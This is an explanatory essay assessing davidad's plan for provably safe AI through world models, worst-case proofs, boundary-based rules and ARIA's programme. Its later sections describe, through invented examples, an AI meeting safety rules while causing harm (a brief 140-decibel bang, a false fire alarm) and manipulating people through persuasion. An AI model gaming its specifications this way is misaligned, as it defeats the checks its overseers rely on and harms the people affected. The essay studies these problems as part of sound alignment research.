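# Gabin Kolly's assessment of davidad's alignment plan: its promise, difficulties and objections

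## The plan the authors explained and why they thought it promising

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that do what people want, including systems more capable than the people in charge of them. In December 2022, David "davidad" Dalrymple sketched a plan for part of that problem in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*. He proposed writing down a mathematical model of the world, training an AI inside it, and proving that the AI avoids catastrophe before letting it act. The post was dense, and davidad called it an early draft. In April 2023, Gabin Kolly and Charbel-Raphaël Segerie explained and assessed the plan for readers of the forum LessWrong in *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*. Segerie later recalled that he had first skimmed davidad's post for fifteen minutes, not really understood it, and decided there was no way it would work, before thinking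 about it again.

The two authors contributed equally to the explainer, and davidad proofread it. They present the plan as they understand it from discussions with him. The criticisms, hopes and conclusion are their joint judgment. They only lightly edited the annex, much of which davidad wrote, so its arguments about governance and its roadmap are mostly his. Kolly's only separate contribution is a comment he left under the post as Gabin, in which he called his picture of davidad's thinking very simplified and probably wrong. In March 2024 davidad marked his original post as largely outdated and pointed readers to the thesis of Safeguarded AI, the research programme he was then running at ARIA, the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency.

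Davidad wanted an AI that would end the "acute risk period", the years in which somebody could build a catastrophically dangerous AI and nobody could reliably prevent it. He saw this AI as a stopgap while people worked out something more ambitious, not as a solution to alignment in general. The large task that would end the period is called the pivotal process. Kolly and Segerie's two examples are nanobots everywhere and a very persuasive chatbot.

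The name comes from the engineer Eric Drexler. In *The Open Agency Model*, he contrasts a single agent, which may resist changes to its goals and keep its plans internal, with an agency, in which planning models take goals as prompts and produce plans that people can read. An agency is divided by role, and a very capable model could fill any of the roles. Davidad's version separates learning about the world from planning, and planning from acting.

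### From a model of the world to action

The first step is to understand the problem, using scientific knowledge and people's wishes as inputs. Language models slightly less capable than AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most intellectual work) would help turn the scientific knowledge into a *world model*, an explicit, human-readable mathematical description of how the world responds to actions. People would check it line by line and keep a record of edits, approvals and disagreements, as programmers and Wikipedia editors do. Kolly and Segerie compare the world model to a cross between Google Earth and the video games Grand Theft Auto and Kerbal Space Program.

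The world model has two parts. An observation function turns the full state of the world into the partial view that an AI would get of it, and a transition model turns earlier states into possible next ones. The transition model uses infra-Bayesianism, which represents uncertainty with a set of probability distributions rather than a single one and evaluates a policy by the worst one in the set. The model also has to work at several scales. For a robot in a room, it can usually leave out the microscopic level, but if the robot is running a chemistry experiment, the model must include enough chemistry to rule out an explosion.

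People's wishes become *desiderata*, formal statements in the language of the world model of what the AI must avoid or achieve. Each one specifies which sequences of states and actions are acceptable. Two examples are not raising anyone's probability of dying and not physically hurting people. Most are prohibitions, because the aim is to avoid catastrophe rather than capture everything people value, but a few describe the pivotal process itself. Language models would help people phrase the desiderata, and other models would search for situations that satisfy all of them but still leave people unhappy. The first step therefore produces a world model and a list of desiderata in the same formal language.

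The second step uses the world model and the desiderata to produce a *policy*, a rule that determines an AI's next action from its past observations and actions. Language models generate rough strategies as a starting point for a neural network. Reinforcement learning (training by reward) then improves the network inside the world model, with rewards that depend on the desiderata. The authors compare this to MuZero, a DeepMind program that plans its moves in Go using a learned model of the game.

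Good scores in training would not guarantee good behaviour in situations the training missed, so the plan adds *formal verification*, mathematical proof that a system satisfies a stated property. It uses model checking, an automated method that examines every behaviour a model allows. A reader's summary under davidad's post gives the deliberately small example of proving that, in every model in the set, there is a fairly high probability that a policy puts two strawberries, identical down to their cells, on a plate and has no other large-scale effect.

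The second step of davidad's plan produces a neural network with a certificate, a proof that the network meets the desiderata with a probability inside a stated range. An untrusted AI can help find this proof, because the design lets AI heuristics change how long the checker takes but never whether its answer is correct. Similarly, a guessed root still has to satisfy the equation. Training would yield several policies that balance the desiderata differently, and a bargaining solver would work out how much each stakeholder values each policy and pick a compromise.

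In the third step, people examine that network with tools that other safety researchers already use. They try to interpret its internals, and they red-team it, attacking it to find failures. Davidad did not think interpretability was essential if the model checking worked, but he expected at least one stakeholder to insist on some. In his original version, the stakeholders also get reports on the proposed policy and on where the world is heading without it. They then vote, or use a similar procedure, to decide whether to deploy the policy or go back.

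The approved policy then acts in the real world. It operates at a high level and hands small jobs, such as writing a program, moving a robot arm or talking with a patient, to narrow agents that it trains in more detailed simulations of small parts of the world. Every agent has a time limit, and its reward turns negative if it has not shut down gracefully by then. People can delete the high-level policy and repeat the earlier steps. The limit on that policy is meant to make sure that people get to reconsider, but the documents differ widely on how long it should be. Kolly and Segerie suggest a week, while davidad's first draft has the founding coalition choose some number of decades.

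### Four assumptions and two premises

The plan works only if four things are true, and davidad gave each a name:

- The Scientific Sufficiency Hypothesis is that people can build, and themselves understand, a world model accurate enough for proofs in it to hold in reality.
- The Deontic Sufficiency Hypothesis is that a list of understandable desiderata is enough to rule out catastrophe.
- The Model-Checking Feasibility Hypothesis is that automated checkers can, soon enough to matter, prove useful bounds on how well a capable policy meets the desiderata.
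- The Time-Bounded Optimization Thesis is that training can produce agents that pursue a task up to a deadline and then stop.

Davidad called all four quite plausible and was "pretty confident" of the last. But in a reply in *All of davidad's Comments + Replies*, he described the architecture as closer to a research agenda than to an engineering project that anyone knows how to carry out, and gave it only about a 30% chance of working in time.

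Kolly and Segerie give two premises to justify such an ambitious plan, but they don't argue for either. The first is that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and its variations will not be enough to align language models. In RLHF, people rate a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the answers they prefer. The second premise is that nobody will be able to reverse-engineer an arbitrary trained model well enough to understand what it is doing, so building an understandable world model from scratch is easier.

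Davidad did supply an argument for the second premise. He granted that a useful neural network will always be larger than anyone's understanding of it. People can discard the parts of a world model they do not understand and use the rest, but they cannot do this with a policy, since the best moves even in a game as simple to describe as Go are beyond human comprehension. But a model checker works on the entire network and does not need a human to follow its mechanisms. Davidad pointed to a verification competition in which entrants proved some robustness properties of VGG16, an image classifier. They needed access to its internal weights, but in his view they did not need to understand how failures come about. The example shows that people can prove something about a network without understanding it, although a property of an image classifier is very far from "causes no catastrophe".

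The first premise has held up less well, at least in the view of davidad, whose plan it motivates. In *Dialogue*, in January 2026, he and Gabriel Alfour debated whether language models had learned what it means to be good. Davidad thought that recent ones had, and that this made alignment "much much easier than I had thought". Alfour replied that the models regularly lie to him. Davidad accepted that they often try to deceive their users and do not reliably behave well, but did not change his view of where they are heading.

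Davidad gave more detail a few days later in a discussion with Vals, *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions*. He puts the remaining risk at 5–8% and still calls it unacceptable. He still thinks human ratings are a poor tool, and prefers rewards that an AI gives, starting from a written constitution. But this is a variation on RLHF, and the plan's premise ruled out such variations too. His evidence is hard for others to weigh because much of it comes from his own long conversations with the models, and he conceded to Alfour that some readers should find this very suspicious. He still sees a use for proofs, and now wants formal verification to catch the remaining deceptions and errors and to help rebuild critical software so that it can withstand attacks. Readers who share Alfour's doubts can keep the premise, but for those who don't, the plan can no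 longer claim to be necessary and has to be judged on whether it is worth the effort.

### Why it might work

Kolly and Segerie put their hopes in a single list, which mixes reasons to expect success with reasons to try. The first item is a reason to expect success. Humans have built enormously complicated things before, such as Google Maps and the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's particle accelerator. Some Airbus models have never had a severe accident, and neither has any of the French utility EDF's more than fifty nuclear plants. Kolly and Segerie wrote that they dreamed of launching aligned AIs as people launched the International Space Station.

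These precedents are good evidence that large organisations can manage complexity and keep dangerous machines safe for decades, but weaker evidence for this plan. Engineers made aircraft safe by testing them and learning from crashes, not by proving theorems about a model of the whole world, and the plan has to work without such failures to learn from. The annex gives a closer precedent in two substantial pieces of software with machine-checked proofs of correctness, the operating-system kernel seL4 and the compiler CompCert. It proposes scaling up that kind of work as one of the intermediate projects.

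The authors said bluntly that the plan was impossible in 2023. They hoped that AI systems almost as general as people, but not yet too dangerous, would do most of the work on the world model. To make this intuitive, they argued that AI will at some level of ability be able to code games like *The Sims* and *Microsoft Flight Simulator* quickly. They thought that going through two million scientific papers, of which a mere handful contain crucial information, would be only a bit more difficult.

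The authors have so far been right about the supply of capable AI. ARIA (2025) stopped the selection for one phase of Safeguarded AI, which would have paid a dedicated team to develop the AI abilities the programme needed. It cited the trend across the last four or five frontier models and said it expected many of those abilities "to come online soon by default". The step from games to the real world is more doubtful, because the world model has to be right wherever an AI under training might benefit from an error in it, while a flight simulator only has to satisfy a player.

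Kolly and Segerie also counted davidad himself among the plan's strengths. They thought a plan like this was heavily tied to its inventor's vision, and they were impressed by his knowledge and his openness to discussion. They mention that he had co-invented a successful cryptocurrency and led a project at MIT to emulate a worm. His LessWrong profile also lists Harvard, Oxford and the company Protocol Labs. Another reader, who had talked with him for more than twenty hours over two months, praised his record of persuading researchers to work on his ideas, but put the chance of a credible alternative to scaled-up language models within a couple of years at only 10–20%. A strong founder helps a project that has to recruit mathematicians and governments, but depending on one person is also a risk. ARIA (2026) has since reported that davidad handed the programme to Nora Ammann after almost three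 years.

### Why it might be worth trying anyway

Several of the other hopes do not depend on the plan succeeding. Kolly and Segerie expected researchers to learn something about world models and human desires from the work, which could help other research agendas or lead to a different plan. They also thought the work suited academic researchers unusually well. In their conclusion, they list automatic formalisation (translating ordinary language into formal language) and the verification of models among the lines of research that could grow out of it. Either would also be useful to people who are not trying to model the whole world.

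They also stressed that researchers could test the assumptions early and with few resources. One proposed experiment starts from an existing model checker, whose speed depends on hand-written rules of thumb. Researchers would log what those rules do on many problems, train a language model to imitate them, replace the rules with it, and then reward it for reaching proofs sooner. Another was a toy "Super Mario" world with infra-Bayesian uncertainty. Davidad claimed more broadly that if any of the four assumptions is false, people will find out before deployment, making the attempt "a flop rather than a catastrophe". This is persuasive for model checking, where failure means that no proof is found, but less so for the world model, where an unnoticed error would let a bad policy through with a valid certificate. The early tests also help only if somebody runs them, and Segerie, reviewing the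 post nearly two years later, named the lack of prototypes as his main concern.

The political hopes for the plan draw on davidad's contribution to the annex. The plan needs an international coalition, and the authors expected that assembling one would improve coordination on AI generally. They also thought the plan gave governments a positive path that is easier to pitch than a slowdown. Davidad argued that decision-makers will join a common project more readily if they can see how it would govern the result, and that such a project can appeal to fairness as well as safety. Different AI companies are good at different parts of the work, so he imagined a project with many partners, like the space station. He added that leaders must already believe that even the winner of an AI race runs a real risk of catastrophe. By January 2026 davidad, the most committed advocate of this part of the case,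 no longer saw much hope in international governance.

Kolly and Segerie's last political argument is that the plan should attract wider support because it is one of the few to address misuse as well as accidents. They do not explain how it addresses misuse, but it probably does so through bargaining. If many stakeholders set the desiderata and approve the policy, no single one can direct the AI against the others. Davidad was more guarded about one version of the problem, the danger of accepting a superintelligent system's arguments. He wrote that the architecture bypasses the accidental form of this danger but that a form of misuse remains.

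The authors begin their overall verdict with "This plan is crazy." They add that the problem is crazy hard too, and that an unorthodox approach is better than no strategy at all. That is a modest standard, and the explainer never claims that the plan will probably work. The authors close with a judgment from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group known for its pessimism about alignment. Soares doubted that davidad's technical hopes would work out, but he thought it rare for anyone to have such hopes at all, together with a plan that was "maybe feasible" if they came true.

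Soares's endorsement is narrower than it appears there. In a comment under *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, evidently his, he explained that he was enthusiastic about testing some specific technical aspects of one part of the plan. He did not find the rest particularly compelling, partly because he had not looked at it closely. Even if that part worked out, his hope for it was mostly in other uses. He still credited davidad with basing the plan on technical machinery specific enough to test.

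## Whether the world can be modelled well enough to prove an AI safe

The machinery that Soares wanted to test depends on the Scientific Sufficiency Hypothesis, the assumption that a world model can be accurate enough for proofs in it to hold in reality. Kolly and Segerie add that running the model must not take too much computing power, because the AI trains inside it. They list five difficulties with the hypothesis and leave most of them unresolved.

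### The five difficulties

The first difficulty in Kolly's assessment is making the model complete enough. A sufficient model might need a large share of everything people know, so the assessment proposes leaving out whatever a verified AI would never touch. It argues that the model needs no advanced physics, because an AI that had passed the check would be too cautious to run risky physics experiments. The check would also stop an AI that might interfere with work at CERN, even without a unified theory of physics. But this only works if the model assumes that something terrible might happen at CERN, and it would need a similarly pessimistic assumption for every other science it omits. The model would still have to cover quantum chemistry and everything at larger scales, with a separate theory for each scale, and nobody can simulate even one room molecule by molecule. The assessment leaves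 open how much of the biosphere or human civilisation the model would have to include.

Formalization means putting all this knowledge into a form that a computer can use. Kolly's assessment cites early work on automatically translating ordinary language into formal language as a reason for some hope. AI systems have since become much better at this, although a theorem contains far more of the information a translator needs than an ecology paper does.

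The authors also knew of no earlier infra-Bayesian simulation of any size. They could not say how to train an AI in one, or whether the computation was feasible.

The plan also requires a common language, which they call a "flexible meta-ontology". Scientists use differential equations with random terms for quantities that vary smoothly, Markov chains for jumps between distinct states, and graphical models for variables that depend on one another probabilistically. Davidad wanted a single formalism for seven such families of models and was looking for it in category theory, which studies how mathematical structures map onto one another.

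Such a general language is likely to be hard to read, and the plan needs many experts to check what others have written in it. Vanessa Kosoy, one of the researchers who developed infra-Bayesianism, claimed that only three people in the world fully understood the series of posts that sets it out. The assessment gives only one encouraging example, AlgebraicJulia, which is software that tries to make category theory usable for non-mathematicians.

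Kolly and Segerie wanted researchers to deal with the missing simulation and the common language before going much deeper into the plan, because they could work on both independently of everything else. The language is also a priority because people would have to write every model, desideratum and proof in it. ARIA's *Compositional World Modelling TA1.1 Theory Programme Discussion Report* (2024) likewise says that all of Safeguarded AI's other technical areas depend in some way on defining this language.

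### Proof against the worst model

Infra-Bayesianism deals with a kind of ignorance that a single probability expresses badly. A financial analyst can estimate ordinary price movements with the Black–Scholes model, a standard tool for pricing options, but has no good basis for the probability of a crash unlike any before it. This is Knightian uncertainty. With a set of distributions, the modeller need not invent a number, and a policy passes only if it is acceptable under every member of the set. If C is the set, π the policy and ε the highest acceptable probability of harm, the test is:

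max P(harm | π) ≤ ε, taken over every P in C

The set is convex, meaning it contains every weighted mixture of its members. A mixture's probability of harm is the weighted average of the probabilities given by the models in it, so it can't exceed the highest of them. A checker therefore only has to examine the unmixed models.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose engineers have two policies for running a chemical plant and three models of how its equipment ages. They will accept at most a 1% probability of a serious accident.

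| Policy | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Worst case | Daily output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.1% | 0.2% | 2.4% | 2.4% | 100 tonnes |
| Slow | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.6% | 40 tonnes |

An engineer who gave the three models equal weight would put the fast policy's risk at 0.9% and approve it. The worst-case rule rejects it because of model 3 and approves the slow one. With only models 1 and 2 in the set, the fast policy would have passed with a proven bound of 0.2%, but if the equipment aged as in model 3, the true risk would have been twelve times that bound. Including model 3 removes this danger but reduces the plant's output by 60 tonnes a day. If the engineers, out of caution, added a fourth model in which even the slow policy had a 1.5% risk, neither policy would pass and the plant would stand idle. Adding a model can never lower the worst case, so a wider set makes the guarantee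 safer but rejects more of the policies that people would like to use.

The hypothesis therefore requires a set of models wide enough to contain something close to reality and narrow enough to let useful policies through. A reader commenting on davidad's post summarised the hope that, for any dangerous policy, at least one model in the set would expose harm that examiners would otherwise miss. The models should also treat freak fluctuations of heat as improbable enough that a policy need not guard against every one. The same reader told davidad that the plan relied mostly on this hypothesis, and that if the idea was sound, a much smaller example should work too. Davidad agreed and said he planned to demonstrate one. Even a successful example would not remove a limitation that Kolly and Segerie acknowledge, which is that a set of models offers no protection against possibilities nobody thought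 to include.

They suggested starting with a small example, the infra-Bayesian "Super Mario", and then modelling an electricity grid. In his later review, Segerie knew of no public version of the game. He argued that somebody should have built it by then if it was simple, and that people needed to know if it was not. A reader who had studied infra-Bayesianism under Kosoy for half a year replied that he had no idea what the phrase could mean, and that Kosoy could not guess either. It could plausibly mean a game with partly unknown rules, in which the player has to survive under every possible version of them, such as whether or not a platform holds. In a later funding call, ARIA asked for prototypes in environments such as Atari games.

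### What a checker can handle

Even a perfect world model would need a checker able to use it, and the Model-Checking Feasibility Hypothesis is that one will be developed in time. Kolly and Segerie were encouraged that researchers had gone from verifying neural networks of about a hundred neurons in 2017 to networks of a million in 2022. The researchers used branch and bound, which divides the possible inputs into regions, computes a guaranteed bound on the network's output in each, and subdivides any region where the bound is too loose.

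Neuron counts are a poor measure of how much work remains, though. A typical result of this kind concerns a single pass through a network, such as whether a small change to an image can alter its label. A policy acts repeatedly, and each action changes what it sees next, so the checker has to track the network and the world together. The authors noted that model checking for agents trained by reinforcement learning worked only in simple environments, and they were unsure whether it could scale within a few years.

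They were also unsure about the training. MuZero, their example of how the policy would learn, could not handle Stratego effectively. Stratego is a board game in which players conceal the ranks of their pieces, and an AI acting in the world would constantly face hidden information. They thought language models might be needed to start the training, but saw no clear way to combine the abilities of language models with the reliability and verifiability they credited to reinforcement learning.

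Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, the revised programme thesis of May 2026, shares some of this doubt. She writes that a closed-form proof that a neural network keeps a power grid stable may not be tractable, and proposes neural certificates as an alternative. The classic certificate is a Lyapunov function, which gives every state of a system a number, like the height of a ball rolling in a bowl. If the number always falls until the system reaches its resting point, the system must settle there, and a checker can confirm this without predicting the path. When nobody can write such a function by hand, a neural network can learn one, and a small trusted program then checks it. Checking a certificate takes far less computation than finding one, but the certificate still holds only for the modelled grid.

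### What AI-written proofs have changed

Writing proofs has become much cheaper. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expected AI to transform the economics of formal verification because a language model's mistakes do little harm when a proof checker rejects invalid proofs and the model can try again. Less than a year later, Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, puts the proofs at 180 million lines. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, puts them at a billion and warns that formally verified systems can still have bugs.

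These results support the model-checking hypothesis, but they bear much less on scientific sufficiency. A program is already a formal object and its processor follows published rules, but nobody has such rules for a city or an ecosystem. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) point out that a checked proof covers only its own model and specification. They write that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to modelling and the choice of assumptions. The assessment's five difficulties lie in these areas.

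The closest thing to the missing prototype comes from outside ARIA. In *Algebraic World Model*, Pan, Yuan and colleagues (2026) had an AI explore 25 video games without being given their rules or goals. The AI writes its guesses about the rules as small programs and tests them against every move recorded so far. If a recorded move contradicts a guess, the AI has to revise or withdraw that guess before exploring further. It then simplifies the surviving rules and translates them into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. The final models were compact, with a median of ten rules per game, and Lean successfully replayed a winning sequence for each of the 183 levels.

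For a harder test, the researchers made two levels impossible by setting the limit on actions just below the fewest needed to win. The AI had to prove that no legal sequence of moves could succeed. It did so by finding, for every state, a lower bound on the number of actions still needed to win. If the bound at the start exceeds the limit, the level can't be won. Lean accepted a proof in all six runs. In two of them, however, the AI had learned the rules wrongly, so its proof, though mathematically valid, overstated the number of actions needed to win. The AI corrected its rules only after the researchers told it that a shorter win existed, and then all six bounds were right.

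Nobody can supply that hint about a catastrophe that has not happened yet. According to Pan and colleagues, their impossibility proofs carry over to the real game when the model can reproduce every optimal winning sequence the game allows. Similarly, the model in davidad's plan would need to be able to reproduce every route to catastrophe open to the AI. The games are deterministic, so the experiment did not use sets of probability distributions, but its two failures illustrate why davidad wanted them. If the AI had kept considering the correct rules alongside its mistaken ones, a worst-case proof would have given only the lower, correct bound.

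### Screens, molecules and robot factories

Readers of the explainer raised concrete cases in which the model looked too hard to build. One gave the deliberately modest example of a screen that reliably shows which Python program a computer is running. An AI could tamper with the screen through a zero-day, a software flaw unknown to the developers. The reader asked whether the world model must therefore contain every undiscovered flaw, or whether people must verify all the software and hardware. Another reader replied that neither is necessary, because training can penalise any action unless the model shows with high confidence that it doesn't exploit a flaw. This pushes the AI towards simple actions that are easy to verify. The first reader agreed that judging actions is easier than certifying entire systems, but doubted that any such method would soon be competitive. This reader added that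 it would be harder still to prove that a sentence will not manipulate the person who reads it.

The objection about software is weaker now than it was in 2023. Ammann cites HACMS, a programme run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, in which formally verified components withstood sustained attack on real systems, including a manned helicopter. Anthropic's results suggest that such work no longer has to take years of expert effort. But verifying selected security properties in 123 libraries is still far from producing a computer without exploitable flaws, and none of this addresses the point about manipulation.

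A reader with years of experience simulating quantum chemistry objected to the explainer's remark that the model "only" has to cover quantum chemistry and higher levels. The reader said that simulating a cube one nanometre across could take days on hundreds of processor cores, and that simulations could not reliably predict whether a material would be a superconductor. But the reader did not think this made the plan unworkable, because the AI could provide instructions for experiments and describe the expected effects, and people could carry out the experiments under strict containment.

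A sceptic who later reviewed the explainer thought it quite implausible that anyone could build and run a provably safe robot factory in this way, yet considered that the least a useful AI should be able to do. The reviewer also did not believe davidad's estimate, reported by Kolly and Segerie, that the world model would be one of humanity's largest scientific projects but would still cost less than the Large Hadron Collider.

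### A prover instead of a simulator

Davidad gave his fullest answer in 2026, in an interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*. He said the model would be used to answer questions such as whether one can prove that the probability of three simultaneous hurricanes is below 1%, which doesn't require forecasting the weather fifteen years ahead. He called it a common misunderstanding that the model would simulate the future. A proof might start from a general limit, such as the total energy in a system. It could then connect different scales by assume-guarantee reasoning, in which each step shows that one component behaves properly as long as its surroundings do.

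This is a good answer to the demand for molecular detail. An engineer can show that a boiler will not release more energy than its fuel contains without simulating molecules. But coarse reasoning gives loose bounds, which rule out useful policies, just as a wide set of models does. A limit on energy also doesn't show whether a new molecule is poisonous.

The reply is hard to reconcile with the explainer's comparison to video games. *Microsoft Flight Simulator* simulates one flight at a time, but a proof has to cover every flight the model allows, so an AI that can code the game has not done what the proof requires. The comparison fits the 2023 plan better than the current one. A policy trained by reinforcement learning needs simulated experience, and davidad's draft included a "verified simulator" that would give it deliberately pessimistic runs. In the version he described in 2026, a confined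 superintelligence receives a problem written in the language of the model and returns a solution with a proof, and it does not have to be trained inside the model.

He also had in mind a factory with a narrower purpose than the sceptic did. People would verify that its robots make only protective masks, and therefore no drones. That claim is much easier to state and check than general safety, although it covers much less.

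Davidad is optimistic about the model itself because good scientific theories are simple. He argues that engineering designs and the proofs about them may be too complicated to understand, but that the proofs will rest on assumptions the scientific community can just about understand. Neural networks can help as long as a proof bounds their errors. For example, a network might propose a solution to the equations of fluid flow, and a checker would measure how far the proposal departs from the equations.

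The argument is strongest for power grids, aircraft and drug manufacturing, which are among the uses he expects. It is weaker for economies and societies, where researchers have found few short laws that hold up. Ammann suggests that modellers in fields such as epidemiology and macroeconomics may have to check for consistency instead of correctness, but a consistent model can still be wrong.

The interview also makes the collider estimate harder to defend. Davidad now expects "many thousands or hundreds of thousands" of scientists to audit the model with help from AI. If each scientist cost $50,000 a year, a hundred thousand working for one year would cost $5 billion, roughly what the collider cost to build. Five thousand would cost $250 million, so his claim could hold at the low end of his range but not at the high end.

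### What ARIA has built

ARIA has worked mainly on the common language. ARIA's *funded projects* lists 22 theory projects, including Kosoy's, in fields such as category theory, probabilistic programming and the certification of AI agents. Together the projects are meant to produce a single dissertation-length definition of the languages for world models, specifications and proof certificates. In May 2026 Ammann still described the common language as an aim. She wants it to handle both ordinary probability and Knightian uncertainty, and compares the ambition to the relational model of 1970, the theory behind SQL databases.

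Davidad said in the interview that a thesis setting out this theory in hundreds of pages would come out in September 2026. ARIA still listed it as an intended output on 24 September, and it does not appear to have come out by early December.

The proof tools are at an earlier stage. Programmers have begun work on Kolm, which davidad describes as more a database than a proof assistant. It would let very large numbers of AI agents build one proof together and check each addition as it arrives. It could also import results that Lean has already verified. In his interview with The Cognitive Revolution, davidad said there was nothing yet to try out and that he expected useful modelling tools at the end of 2027.

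## Whether safety can be written as rules that an AI cannot satisfy in the wrong way

Even with a perfect world model and a working checker, people could only verify that an AI follows the rules they gave it. The plan also assumes that some set of rules is enough to keep people safe. This assumption is called the Deontic Sufficiency Hypothesis ("deontic" means to do with duties and prohibitions). In davidad's original wording, people can find a set of understandable features of the modelled future, each measuring some kind of violation over a limited period, such that keeping them all near zero makes an existential catastrophe very unlikely. Keeping them at zero must also be feasible with technology within the reach of science, since rules that no policy could follow would be useless.

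Kolly and Segerie explain the idea with an example of davidad's. Keeping the sound below 80 decibels protects a listener's hearing, and nobody has to understand music to do it. Similarly, a rule against killing people does not need a theory of the good life. In *A list of core AI safety problems* (2023), davidad gave supplying clean water as an example of the few limited tasks that people might specify alongside the prohibitions.

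Davidad was optimistic about finding rules that would keep people safe for a few weeks, until somebody found a better solution. Finding such rules is easier than outer alignment, or giving an AI the right goal. But the AI would carry out a pivotal process with great influence over the world, and Kolly and Segerie warned that relying on a partial solution for decades could be risky.

Some harms do take that long to appear. A commenter under *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* imagined an AI that automates the entire economy, waits until people can no longer run it themselves, and then stops maintaining it. People die, although the AI never touches anyone. The compilation's author replied that this would be theft if the AI had promised its support, but the rules would prevent it only if somebody had thought to include that promise.

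### Boundaries as a definition of harm

Davidad hoped to define harm without listing every kind of it, by having the AI respect boundaries. A boundary separates a living system from its surroundings, like a cell's membrane or a person's skin. *«Boundaries» for formalizing an MVP morality* presents respect for boundaries as a minimal morality for the first powerful AIs, and davidad commented there that it was his "current best hope for deontic sufficiency".

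The mathematics comes from Markov blankets. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that screens off an inside from an outside, so that anyone who knows the state of the blanket learns nothing more about the inside by looking at the outside. The AI researcher Andrew Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, adapted the concept to living things. He divides the world into the inside of the organism (V), the environment (E), and a boundary with two parts. The environment mainly controls the passive part (P), which includes the senses, and the organism mainly controls the active part (A), which includes its muscles. Infiltration is the influence that gets in without passing through P. For one step in time it is:

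I(V′, A′ ; E | V, A, P)

The primes mark the next moment, and I stands for conditional mutual information. It measures how much knowing the environment would help an observer who already knows V, A and P predict the organism's next state. If the environment affects a person only through the senses, infiltration is zero.

A rule could then require the AI to keep infiltration close to zero. The rule would cover violence and pandemics because they come from outside the body. In the explainer's annex, davidad said it probably would not cover cancer, which takes place inside the blanket. An AI that crossed the blanket to cure cancer would break the rule. He accepted this because the rules only have to make human survival very likely.

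Consent makes it harder to write safety as rules about boundaries. Critch distinguishes crossing a boundary from violating it. Two single-celled organisms that exchange DNA cross each other's boundaries, but neither violates the other's if each opens up through its own decision process. In a 2024 dialogue, *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, davidad gave the example of a patient who agrees to let a surgeon cut out a tumour. An overzealous protector of boundaries would stop the operation, and the patient could not overrule it. He hoped that "boundary protocols" would solve this but did not see how to work out the mathematics. He also agreed that people would have to specify clean air, clean water and a few other things separately. A reader added harder cases, such as when a foetus gets its own boundary and how much alcohol somebody may serve a guest.

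A rule against infiltration also leaves room for manipulation, because a persuasive lie reaches the mind through the ears and need not cause any infiltration. Davidad answered that the world model should assume very little about how people make decisions. In a worst-case proof, the AI then can't count on people reacting conveniently, so its surest way to keep their lives close to the status quo is to leave them alone. This might work for an AI that runs a factory, but a pivotal process is supposed to change the status quo.

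Researchers also disagree about whether Markov blankets can pick out a person. A participant in the discussion of *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets* argued that, unless a model specifies in advance where an agent will be, nobody can know which variables make up its blanket without already having located the agent. The participant still thought that boundaries are basically Markov blankets. In *Criticism of Markov blankets as «boundaries» from Abram Demski*, Demski, another AI researcher, knew of no framework that worked but saw no fundamental reason why one could not exist. He wanted a mathematical definition of trying not to violate another agent's boundary. He later withdrew part of his criticism, but the plan does need such a definition.

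### What Kolly wanted to see

Kolly's comment under the explainer is about the same missing definition. A reader had asked whether the world model would have to simulate human behaviour, economics and politics as well as the hard sciences. Kolly, commenting as Gabin, said he thought davidad would answer that people need to be really sure only that the AI is "locally nice". This mainly means it doesn't hurt anyone, except perhaps for a good reason such as stopping an attacker. The rules have to prevent it from using weapons, but also from removing the oxygen or increasing radiation. That requires a mathematical model of human boundaries and a proof that the AI will respect them.

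He concluded that physics and chemistry need finer modelling than economics and politics. A working time limit would stop the AI from affecting the world after a short period, and people could then revise the rules or the model if the results were bad. A coarse model of society would therefore be enough, and nobody should simulate millions of people. This argument assumes that people can notice and undo social harm once the AI has stopped. Often they can, but an AI could set off a bank run or a war within a week, and deleting the AI would not end either one.

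Kolly wrote that he did not know whether this view was reasonable, and that he would be a bit sceptical until he saw the mathematical model or a very convincing prototype. Critch's definition was already six months old when the explainer came out, but it takes the complete state of the world as given and uses a single global clock, which davidad called clearly inadequate. It would need much more work before a checker could apply it as a rule to a modelled city.

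ARIA's programme now describes a simpler kind of rule. Ammann's example is an upper bound on the probability of a harmful outcome, relative to what would happen if the system did nothing. Such a rule can be used without locating a boundary, but someone still has to specify which outcomes are harmful.

### Following the rule and causing the harm

Kolly and Segerie do not argue at length that an AI might satisfy the rules in an unwanted way. The plan uses language models to look for such loopholes, but Kolly and Segerie say it is uncertain whether the overall approach is robust.

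The decibel rule can serve as an illustration, with invented details. An AI is planning a three-hour concert and earns a reward whenever the audience's heart rate jumps. The engineers write the safety rule as an average, so that the mean sound level over the evening must stay below 80 decibels. The decibel scale is logarithmic, so they average the sound energy, where tᵢ is the time spent at level Lᵢ and T is the total time:

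average level = 10 log₁₀ [ (1/T) Σ tᵢ × 10^(Lᵢ/10) ]

The AI plays soft music at 70 decibels and adds a single five-millisecond bang at 140 decibels, about as loud as a gunshot. The average is 77.5 decibels, so the AI has followed the rule, but it may have damaged people's hearing. Suppose a second AI finds this loophole, and the engineers require the sound to stay below 80 decibels at every moment, as davidad's version does. The first AI then raises heart rates with a false fire alarm at 75 decibels, and people get hurt rushing for the exits.

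The corrected rule protects hearing, which is all davidad claimed for it. But loud sound is the main threat to hearing at a concert, so one number covers most of the danger. The Deontic Sufficiency Hypothesis requires a list of rules that protects human survival, where the threats are far more varied.

Soares raised a similar problem under davidad's post, where he summarised the plan as a theorem about two strawberries. An untrusted AI would search for a policy that provably satisfies this logical statement, but he noted that anything able to find one "is putting adversarial pressure on your theorem". Any policy that makes the statement true would be accepted, including one that exploits a difference between its literal meaning and what people intended. He thought the statement might still be somewhat useful even if it could not withstand a superintelligent adversary.

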